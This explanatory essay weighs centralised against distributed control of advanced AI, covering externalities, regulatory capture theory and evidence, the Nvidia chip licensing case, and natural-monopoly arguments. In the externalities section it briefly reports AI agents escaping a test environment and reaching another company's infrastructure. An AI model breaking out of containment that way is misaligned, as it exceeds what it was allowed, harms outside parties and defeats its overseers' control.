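# Centralised and Distributed Control of Advanced AI: How Each Extreme Fails

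## What it means to centralise or distribute control over AI

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices that people use to steer how artificial intelligence is made and used. One ongoing dispute is whether one body or many should control the most advanced systems. Centralisation places a given kind of control in one body, while distribution spreads it across many bodies that decide independently. Distribution is pure when nothing coordinates those bodies.

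One decision about AI is whether a company may release a model it has trained that writes excellent software but can also break into the computers of hospitals and power stations.

Suppose one agency decides for the whole world. Its staff examine the model once and give one answer, which holds everywhere. A good answer protects everybody, but if the answer is bad, no other authority can act differently.

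If fifty national agencies each make this decision, the effect depends largely on how the company releases the model. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet, each agency's decision can apply in its own country. Thirty countries might get the model and twenty go without, though a criminal in one of the thirty can still use it to attack a hospital in one of the twenty. If the company instead publishes the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), anyone can run or alter the resulting open-weight model. Nobody can recall weights once they leave the provider's control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Permission from one agency is then enough to make the model available everywhere, even if the other forty-nine refuse.

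### Building, rule-making and access

People who argue over "centralising AI" often mean different things by it. They may mean control over who builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. They may also mean the power to set and enforce rules for users and for developers (the organisations that train frontier AI), or control over who can use a finished model, for what, and who can cut them off. One body can hold any one of these powers while the others remain distributed.

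One government can determine access to an AI model worldwide without any change in the number of developers, as happened in June 2026. The US government directed Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not cover them.

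The opposite combination, fully centralised development with fairly wide access, is possible in theory. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Such a project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them.

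Keeping the three apart also clears up complaints that seem to contradict each other. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the world's protections against AI risks fragmented and warned that the capacity to turn AI into weapons is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He was right on both points, since the first concerned rules and the second concerned building.

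With access left aside for a moment, building and rule-making combine in four ways.

| | One rule-maker | Many rule-makers |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer** | A state project under one agency. Nearest precedent: the US nuclear-weapons programme from 1947, under the Atomic Energy Commission | A private monopoly facing many regulators. Nearest precedent: ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which sells under many governments' rules |
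| **Many developers** | Many firms under one regulator. Nearest precedent: US airlines, whose safety the Federal Aviation Administration oversees | Many firms under many regulators. Example: frontier AI in late 2026 |

Access can be wide or narrow in any of the four cells. In late 2026, for instance, OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) and Anthropic both reserve their strongest hacking-related capabilities for users whose identity they have checked, and each sets its own criteria for who qualifies. A developer of open-weight models cannot restrict access in this way.

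The table also doesn't show who holds power inside each body. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public, describes two centres of control. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, will be able to elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. So "one developer" may mean seven people, a board or a trust, and the difference matters a good deal if that developer is the only one.

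### A spectrum, and the loaded words for it

The best-known academic treatment of the question, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), concerns rule-making between states. It defines centralisation as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues falls under a single institution, normally a global one. It illustrates the range with trade, which is highly but not entirely centralised under the World Trade Organization, and the environment, where hundreds of treaties overlap and no body has authority over them all. It adds that some fragmentation will persist as long as there is no global government.

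The pure extremes are therefore ideal types, simplified cases that no real arrangement matches but that show which way each force pushes. Any real single body has internal divisions, and Forethought notes that teams within one AGI project might race one another much as companies do. Separate rule-makers, meanwhile, watch and copy each other. California passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries it out affects AI governance across the United States and abroad. If fifty agencies all follow California, control is in practice much less distributed than their number suggests.

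The vocabulary makes the spectrum harder to see. Cihon and colleagues observe that "decentralisation" tends to sound like praise and "fragmentation" like blame, although both can describe the same set of institutions. For example, two speakers at a panel in Washington in December 2026 discussed the same American state AI laws in very different terms. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", while Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked for one harmonised national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA had earlier asked Connecticut's governor to veto a state AI law, arguing that it risked creating "a fragmented regulatory environment".

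Distribution refers to how many bodies make decisions about AI. Fragmentation, in the strict sense, is a defect in what those bodies produce, where several rules or technical standards for one matter duplicate, contradict or fail to connect with each other. Control can be distributed without much fragmentation, and this is roughly the aim of *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026). The paper condemns present AI policy as an incoherent patchwork, yet recommends a "polycentric" system, one with several centres of decision. These positions are consistent because the paper objects to today's rules for resting on incompatible ideas of what AI is, and its remedy keeps the many centres while adding checks between them.

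### Externalities

The number of deciders matters even if each of them is competent and means well, mainly because of externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decider.

Decisions about frontier AI can easily harm people who had no part in making them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents escaped their test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others and had no part in the decision to run the test. Customers who misuse AI can also harm outsiders. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers whom it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*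 (2026). Some of those breaches probably hurt nobody outside the company, and Anthropic says it restricts or blocks such customers after investigating. Until it does, it collects their fees while any victims bear the damage. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would affect far more people than those who buy the shares.

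Some invented figures show how externalities spoil uncoordinated decisions. Suppose that fifty countries each have one developer with a dangerous model, and one regulator. Releasing a model earns its home country $2 billion. It also carries a 1-in-100 chance of a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage, spread evenly over the fifty countries. The expected damage from one release is:

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion, or $0.1 billion for each country.

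A regulator that counts only its own country's gains and losses compares a $2 billion gain with $0.1 billion of expected damage, and approves the release. The other forty-nine regulators do the same. Each country then gains $2 billion from its own developer but faces 50 × $0.1 billion = $5 billion of expected damage from all the releases, which leaves it $3 billion worse off than if everyone had refused. A country that refused alone would be even worse off, because it would give up $2 billion to avoid $0.1 billion of expected damage. A single regulator answerable to all fifty countries would compare the $2 billion gain from each release with its $5 billion of total expected damage, and refuse it.

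The example assumes that the risks from separate releases add up and that other countries get no benefit from a release. If each model instead brought other countries $4 billion of benefits, the worldwide gain of $6 billion would exceed the $5 billion of expected damage, and the single regulator would approve. Externalities can also lead independent decision-makers to do too little of something good. For example, a developer that publishes a useful safety technique pays for the research, while its rivals and their customers share the benefit.

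Giving control to a single body does not by itself solve this problem. A lone private developer that earns $2 billion from a release and would bear a fiftieth of the damage makes the same calculation as the national regulators. The problem is solved only if the decision-makers have to take into account everyone their decision affects. The National Governors Association, which represents the governors of the US states, followed this principle in its November 2026 proposal for dividing authority. It asked that the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope and that states keep room to govern uses in areas they already oversee, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. The principle also extends beyond the federal government, because risks of international scope fall partly on people who have no vote in the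 US.

### Why few organisations can build frontier AI

Building advanced AI is more concentrated than making rules for it because of the inputs required. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, data centres and electricity to run them, vast amounts of text, code and other data, and researchers and engineers with scarce skills. Developers also need enough money to pay for all of this well before customers do. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half its revenue. *The New York Times* put its agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, though The Indian Express cautions that some are conditional. The company has raised $141 billion from investors, by Mowshowitz's count. Its computing suppliers include Google and SpaceXAI, which train competing models,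 so even a leading developer depends on its rivals. Few organisations can pay such sums, and most governments cannot. However, coming close to the frontier is cheaper than leading it. Firefox maker Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

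### The world in late 2026

The world in late 2026 therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, with several leading developers, many rule-makers and no binding global authority.

The United States alone has many AI rule-makers. Tam, in *United States*, describes a federal government that has largely preferred voluntary safeguards, while states have made their own rules. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the CCIA, counting AI laws of every kind, found 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Preemption, in which a higher level of government displaces the law of a lower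 one, would reduce the number of rule-makers. The main federal attempts so far have been an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of them is a statute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may still move faster.

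Even the federal position is hard to classify. The White House set up a voluntary process for evaluating advanced models before release. In July, Hess (2026) asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether it was truly voluntary. By October, the administration had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026) called the process a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. If Conner is right, the United States has a single authority controlling the release of advanced models, as well as many legislators.

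Abroad, the European Union has its own binding AI Act, and Russia has had an AI law in force since September 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*), and the number of signatories has since reached 38. However, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Клерк.ру, 2026) lists the organisation's tasks as exchanging technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research, and does not mention forbidding a release. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, which they do not yet have.

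### How each extreme can fail

Critics of centralisation usually have these failures in mind:

- Regulatory capture: a narrow interest, by its own efforts, turns rules or enforcement away from the public interest and towards itself.
- Monopoly: one supplier faces no effective competition.
- Cartel: competitors agree to limit output, price, quality or innovation.
- Seizure of power: the people who command a single AI project use it to take control of a state.
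- Uncorrected error: one decision-maker's mistake applies everywhere, and no independent body can act otherwise.

Critics of distribution point to these:

- Fragmentation: rules or standards for one matter duplicate, contradict or fail to connect with each other.
- A race to the bottom among developers: each lowers its safety standards because others do or might, and all end up worse off by their own lights.
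- A race to the bottom among governments and auditors: governments competing for investment, or auditors competing for clients, relax what they demand of developers.
- The unilateralist's curse: when any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them decides, so the step happens too often.

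## Regulatory capture

Anyone affected by a regulator's decisions has a reason to try to influence them. Regulatory capture occurs when a narrow interest succeeds at the public's expense. That interest is usually the regulated industry, but it can also be a trade union or a profession. Capture can happen when legislators write a law, when an agency fills in the details, or when inspectors choose which companies to pursue.

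Capture is easy to confuse with expert advice, lobbying and bribery. Suppose an agency is designing a test of whether an AI model can break into computer networks. If a developer's engineers point out that the draft misses a common method of attack, they are giving expert advice, and the public is safer when the agency adds it. If the developer argues for a cheaper test at a hearing, that is lobbying, and the agency can still refuse. If the developer pays an official to pass its model, that is bribery. The agency would be captured if the developer's efforts led it to repeatedly choose tests that suited the developer and left the public less safe.

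A developer might capture its regulator without breaking any law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator for AI partly because of the danger of capture, stresses that capture need not involve corruption. Bribery can also happen without capture. If a company pays a clerk to speed up a permit it would have received anyway, it commits a crime but hardly changes whom the rules serve.

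Expert advice is hard to separate from capture, because officials need information that only the companies have, such as how they trained a model and which safeguards failed in their own tests. An agency that refused to talk to developers would probably write worse rules. However, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise have their own interests in the outcome. It considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. An agency is in a much better position if its staff can check a company's claims, or if it can ask a rival company or a university.

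### Stigler's theory

The modern theory of capture comes largely from the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Many people at the time thought that governments regulated industries to protect the public, and that harmful regulations were either side effects of pursuing some social goal or occasional perversions. Stigler's article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

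Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. He thought an industry might want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. Control over entry is often worth more than money. Quotas on oil imports cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the oil industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But Stigler argued that existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business. Airlines had an even better arrangement, because when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not licensed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

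In AI, an expensive licence for training frontier models would keep out new developers. The same concern underlies the charge that an AI slowdown would serve the companies already in the lead. A ban on open-weight models would help closed developers by removing a substitute for their services, much as a ban on margarine would help butter producers. Either measure might still be good for the public, but the theory gives a reason to look closely at who is asking for it and why.

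Stigler's best evidence came from the limits that every American state placed on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly over short distances, so if railways were influencing the rules, the limits should have been strictest where rail journeys were short, and they were. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the trains.

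His other test was much less successful. He expected larger and more urban occupations to get licensing laws earlier, since they would have more votes and could organise more easily. Across eleven occupations, from barbers to dentists, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and Stigler said the results were not robust.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse costs

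A democracy can adopt rules that cost the public more than they bring the industry, because the gains go to a few firms while the losses are spread across many people. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million to one firm and costs 100 million people $3 each. The public pays $300 million, so the country as a whole is $200 million worse off. The firm can spend $50 million on getting the rule and still come out $50 million ahead. Most of the public will sensibly ignore the proposal, because an hour spent reading it is worth more to each of them than the $3 they stand to lose.

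Voters could campaign together, but everyone would benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they had contributed, so many would leave it to others. Industries have this free-rider problem too. Stigler guessed that it is smaller in concentrated industries, which can therefore invest more in campaigns for legislation. Few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries also makes ten well-funded enemies, and few voters will notice the savings.

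This argument is weaker when the people who lose are few and organised. Veterinarians were the only occupation in Stigler's sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, and they obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock. AI developers also have organised opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will threaten the interests of schools and universities, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies, among others. These groups might restrain developers, but they could also capture the regulator themselves. For example, lawyers could press for a ban on accurate, cheap AI legal advice.

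### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler thought researchers should infer the true purpose of a regulation from who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this method. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will almost always find some.

Carpenter and Moss are also wary of treating anecdotes as proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who was about to become attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that regulated railways. Olney predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture, but, as Carpenter and Moss say, it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

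They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should therefore provide:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

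Suppose a legislature drops yearly safety audits from an AI bill after developers lobby against them. To call this capture, a critic would have to argue that the audits would have prevented enough harm to justify their cost, and be open to correction if the cost turned out higher. Comparing drafts of the bill would easily show the change. It would be harder to show that lobbying caused it, because the legislators might have dropped the audits after learning that there were too few qualified auditors. Letters, meeting records or an amendment in a company's own wording would help to establish the cause.

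Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since industries rarely document their intentions for outsiders. Cultural capture is especially hard to prove. An official who has worked with an industry for years may come to share its assumptions without noticing, but under their definition this is capture only if the companies deliberately set out to cause it. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board perhaps the closest American case to meeting the whole standard, but even there they are unsure how much of the Board's behaviour the airlines caused.

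This seems the right standard for accusing an agency of capture, but it is too demanding for taking precautions. A government can bar officials from owning shares in the companies they regulate without first proving that such shares have changed a decision.

Capture also comes in degrees, and the right response depends on the degree. Suppose an AI safety agency free of interference would bring the public $10 billion a year in net benefits. If industry influence reduces this to $4 billion, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the agency than without it. If influence turns the benefit into a $1 billion loss, the capture is strong, and the government should abolish or completely replace the agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is common, and think many people who find some capture wrongly conclude that the regulation should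 be abolished.

Deregulation can result from capture. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when companies get rules weakened or get an agency to stop enforcing them. Stigler worried mostly about industries that wanted more regulation to keep rivals out. In AI, an expensive licence and a missing safety rule could both result from capture, so a rule's strictness is weak evidence of whether an industry has captured its regulator.

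### Studies of capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. The experts mainly feared corrosive forms of capture: no regulation of AI, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals too heavily over others. The channels of influence they named most often were:

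| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (influence over which issues policymakers take up) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over research and researchers) | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

If the experts are right, much of the influence comes before anyone drafts a rule, which makes it hard to detect by comparing a draft with the final text. But these figures count the interviews in which a channel came up, and don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample is also small, at 17 people, and the interviews took place in 2024 or earlier, before the state AI laws and federal chip decisions of the following two years.

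In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined news coverage instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months and used earlier research to help list 27 mechanisms that enable capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and "hyping technologies". The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They also recorded the arguments that people in the articles used to justify industry influence. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

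These results depended heavily on the choice of articles. The team drew 25 at random from a collection of stories about regulation and capture that its own experts had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of four events: the EU's negotiations over its AI Act, and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though reporters may never learn of private lobbying.

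Two members of the team read each article separately, and they often disagreed. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms in 44, and none of the same in 35. They settled the differences by discussion and left out mechanisms on which they could not agree. That is a reasonable way to reach a single set of labels, but another team might well have arrived at a different total.

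Most of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, and Birhane and colleagues did not design their study to apply it. For example, a company that ignores copyright law has broken a rule but not necessarily changed it, and a chief executive who complains of red tape may not persuade anyone. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or how these mechanisms affect regulation, but unfortunately they still treat their findings as showing the "breadth and depth" of capture. Their list is most useful as a guide to where an investigator might look.

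### Election spending

Stigler described a political party as a seller that needs votes and resources from an industry. AI investors and executives began supplying the resources well before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Birhane and colleagues report that a new super PAC, whose founders included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies that favour the industry. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates.

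Political spending can work as a threat as well as a reward. Carpenter and Moss mention models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but holds back for fear of political retaliation. Similarly, if a committee spends heavily against one legislator who sponsored an AI bill, others may decide not to sponsor one, even if nobody bribes them or speaks to them.

The pledge is good evidence of action and intent, but it doesn't show that policy changed, or that any change went against the public interest, since donors can sincerely believe that lighter regulation would benefit everyone. The elections also gave some reason to doubt that money would decide policy. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau and colleagues, and incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.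 Stigler's theory depends on voters not finding it worthwhile to pay attention. Many evidently do pay attention to AI, although they are more likely to follow a dispute over a local data centre than the wording of a safety test.

### Does centralisation invite capture?

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central institution may be cheaper to lobby because there is only one place to apply pressure. Capturing it is also worth more, because whoever does so gains the authority that makes it effective. They cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic as evidence that no institution is fully immune to capture.

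One argument against spreading AI governance across many institutions is that powerful groups can send people to every meeting more easily than small groups can. A consumer group with two employees can prepare well for one agency's hearing, but not for fifty. A company with two hundred lobbyists can attend all fifty, and at many of them it may be the only group there.

Whether distributing control makes regulatory capture harder depends on how many bodies a firm must sway and how hard each is to sway. Suppose swaying one well-guarded central body takes 30 units of effort, and swaying each of ten local bodies takes 10. If the firm needs all ten, distribution raises the total effort from 30 to 100. If one lax body is enough, distribution lowers it to 10. The two arrangements require the same effort when the firm needs exactly three of the ten.

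A developer may need approval from every country where it sells access to a model, but from only one if it publishes the weights. It also needs only one willing country to host the training of a risky model. Carpenter and Moss note that banks have similarly chosen their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous regulator.

Suppose each regulator, central or local, has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten is captured is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, while the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Distribution therefore protects very well against a company that needs every regulator's agreement, but very poorly against one that needs only a single regulator's.

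Real regulators are not independent of one another, because they read the same research, hire from the same companies and copy one another's laws. Lobbyists can also reuse work from one regulator on the next. If a firm spends 10 to sway the first local body, but only 2 on each of the other nine because it already has its draft bill and studies, swaying all ten costs 10 + 9 × 2 = 28, slightly less than swaying the central body. Distribution protects best against capture when local bodies do their own research and employ their own experts, which is expensive.

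Central and local bodies can also exist together, which the comparison so far has ignored. A firm may then be able to sway the central body and have it override the rest. Carpenter and Moss describe how two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. They treat such preemption as a favourite recent means of deregulation. In the example, the firm would pay 30 to be rid of all ten local rules. American technology companies that ask for a single federal AI law may only want to avoid the cost of following dozens of different ones, so the request alone is not evidence of capture. But the content of a single federal law would matter far more to them, and to everyone else, than the content of any one state's law.

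Local bodies are not necessarily easier to capture than national ones, though economists have often presumed so because a local elite can dominate a small government more easily than a large one. In *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* (1999), Bardhan and Mookherjee modelled parties competing for votes while interest groups lobby them. Several factors supported the presumption, including that interest groups are less cohesive at national level. But decentralisation increased capture only in districts with high inequality, and reduced it in those with low inequality. Sharing power between parties nationally, through coalitions or proportional representation, also limited capture at the centre. Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that only empirical research could settle how much capture occurs at each level.

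The nearest AI equivalent of an unequal district is probably a small state or country that depends on one company for much of its tax revenue, perhaps because it hosts the company's data centres. Its regulator might be very easy to influence. A large country with many industries would have less to fear from any one of them. Private regulators could be even easier to influence. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) acknowledges the danger that regulators who sell their services to AI companies will help those companies cheat.

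A captured central regulator can harm everyone, while a captured local one mainly harms its own residents, unless its decisions have large effects elsewhere. Distributed control is therefore better for ordinary consumer uses of AI, where one bad regulator does limited damage and people elsewhere can compare results. A central body that is well protected against capture is better suited to decide on the release of dangerous models, because their harm crosses borders.

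### The licensing of Nvidia chips for China

The US Commerce Department decides whether American companies may export their most advanced AI chips. This makes it the kind of single target for capture that critics of centralisation warn about. Its dealings with Nvidia, the world's leading maker of these chips, are a good test of what capture means in practice.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. *The New York Times* later found that the Commerce Department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or assemble servers with them, as Lau and colleagues report. Some had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Licensing records that Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, released in November 2026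 show that Commerce had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as of 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, though they may not have been when Commerce approved the sales. None of the chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

According to the *Times*, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions.

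All this is suspicious, but Carpenter and Moss would want an account of the public interest before calling it capture. If export controls exist to keep advanced computing power away from China's military, approving buyers with military ties works against that purpose. A defender of the sales could reply that Americans are safer if Chinese developers depend on American chips than if they learn to make their own. To answer that, a critic would need evidence, such as what the buyers use the chips for and how quickly Chinese manufacturers are catching up.

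The administration allowed sales that it had previously blocked, but its reasons are unclear. Huang lobbied and then got what he wanted, though the president may have wanted the sales anyway, perhaps as a concession in trade talks. The approvals also covered AMD, which would fit a general change of policy as well as it would fit successful lobbying by the whole industry. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the advice that officials gave on each licence, before and after their contacts with the companies. The case for capture would be stronger if specialists had recommended refusal and their superiors had overruled them without giving a security reason. It would also help to know whether Commerce refused similar applications from companies that had not lobbied.

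Handing the Megaspeed smuggling case to the Justice Department may have been a way to bury it, or the evidence may have become strong enough for a criminal prosecution. To tell which, investigators would have to find out what Nvidia's lawyers asked for, who decided on the transfer, and what prosecutors did next. Lutnick's case raises a different issue. An official who favours a company because his family owns its shares has a serious conflict of interest, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition this is capture only if the company also worked to obtain the favour.

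Commerce has since become stricter. On 16 November it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. A completely captured department would be unlikely to do this, though Commerce acted only after newspapers had reported on its record and while Congress was pressing for tighter controls. Outside scrutiny may be providing some of the protection against capture that critics of centralisation expect from additional regulators.

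Members of both parties now want to limit the department's discretion. One bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. If it passes, a company that wants to sell those chips there will have to persuade Congress to change the law, which should be much harder than persuading one department to grant a licence.

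## Monopoly and cartels among AI developers

A monopolist has power because its customers have no other supplier. Unlike a company that captures a regulator, it doesn't have to win over legislators or officials. Competitors can gain similar power by forming a cartel, in which they agree not to compete.

A developer with no effective rival has a monopoly and can double the price of its model. If three developers agree to double their prices together, they have formed a cartel. If a developer persuades an agency to refuse its only rival a licence so that it can double its price, it has captured the agency.

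A cartel has features of both extremes of control. It can arise only where there are several independent developers, but its members then make one decision for the whole market, much as a single company would. Cartels tend to break down because each member earns most by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep to it. Members who want the agreement to last need a way to check on one another.

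### Why frontier AI might be a natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all the customers at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Water supply is a common example, since a second set of pipes under the same streets would be expensive without delivering more water. RAND, an American research organisation, sees features of a natural monopoly in the market for foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), as Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026).

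The argument begins with the cost of training, which a developer must pay before it has a single customer. Copying the finished model then costs almost nothing, although each answer it gives still uses chips and electricity. Suppose that training a model costs $10 billion a year, serving each customer costs $50 a year, and there are 200 million customers:

| Developers, with equal shares of the market | Total cost | Cost per customer |
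|---|---|---|
| One | $20 billion | $100 |
| Two | $30 billion | $150 |
| Four | $50 billion | $250 |

Unequal market shares make it hard for the smaller developer to survive. If one developer has 150 million customers and the other has 50 million, their costs per customer are about $117 and $250. The larger one can charge $150 and make $5 billion a year in profit. At that price, the smaller one loses $100 on every customer.

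The larger developer can then spend its profit on training a better model, which attracts more customers and pays for the next one. Its rival has to find investors to cover its losses.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap further. Suppose a leader is two months ahead and its AI doubles the speed of its research, while its rival's weaker AI speeds research up by only half. In a year, the leader makes what used to be 24 months of progress and the rival makes 18, so the gap grows from two months of progress to eight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Such acceleration favours a monopoly only if the leader's research speeds up more than its rivals' research does.

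Growth in the market makes a natural monopoly less likely. If the number of customers in the example rose to 2 billion and nothing else changed, one developer could supply them for $55 each and two could do so for $60. Many customers would pay $5 more for a model that suited them better. Barnett (2026) describes explosive growth since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, with hundreds of millions of people now using generative AI. But if the cost of training also rose tenfold, to $100 billion, the costs per customer would return to $100 and $150. The advantage of a single developer therefore depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market, and both have been rising.

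Imitation also weakens the leader's position. A rival can hire the leader's engineers, read its published research or train a cheaper model on the answers its model gives, a technique called distillation. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag by four months. That delay matters little to a company that sorts invoices with AI, but it may be too long for one that uses AI to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals do.

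### Evidence of competition

Frontier AI did not look much like a monopoly in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of lead on its capability index from February 2024 to June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. If the leader's advantages were as strong as the theory suggests, the lead should have changed less and less often.

The count is limited evidence because two companies that kept overtaking each other could produce 17 changes of lead while everyone else fell behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks something like this is happening. He judges from revenues and benchmark scores that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier, and expects others to struggle to catch up. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research may also be further ahead than any public ranking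 suggests.

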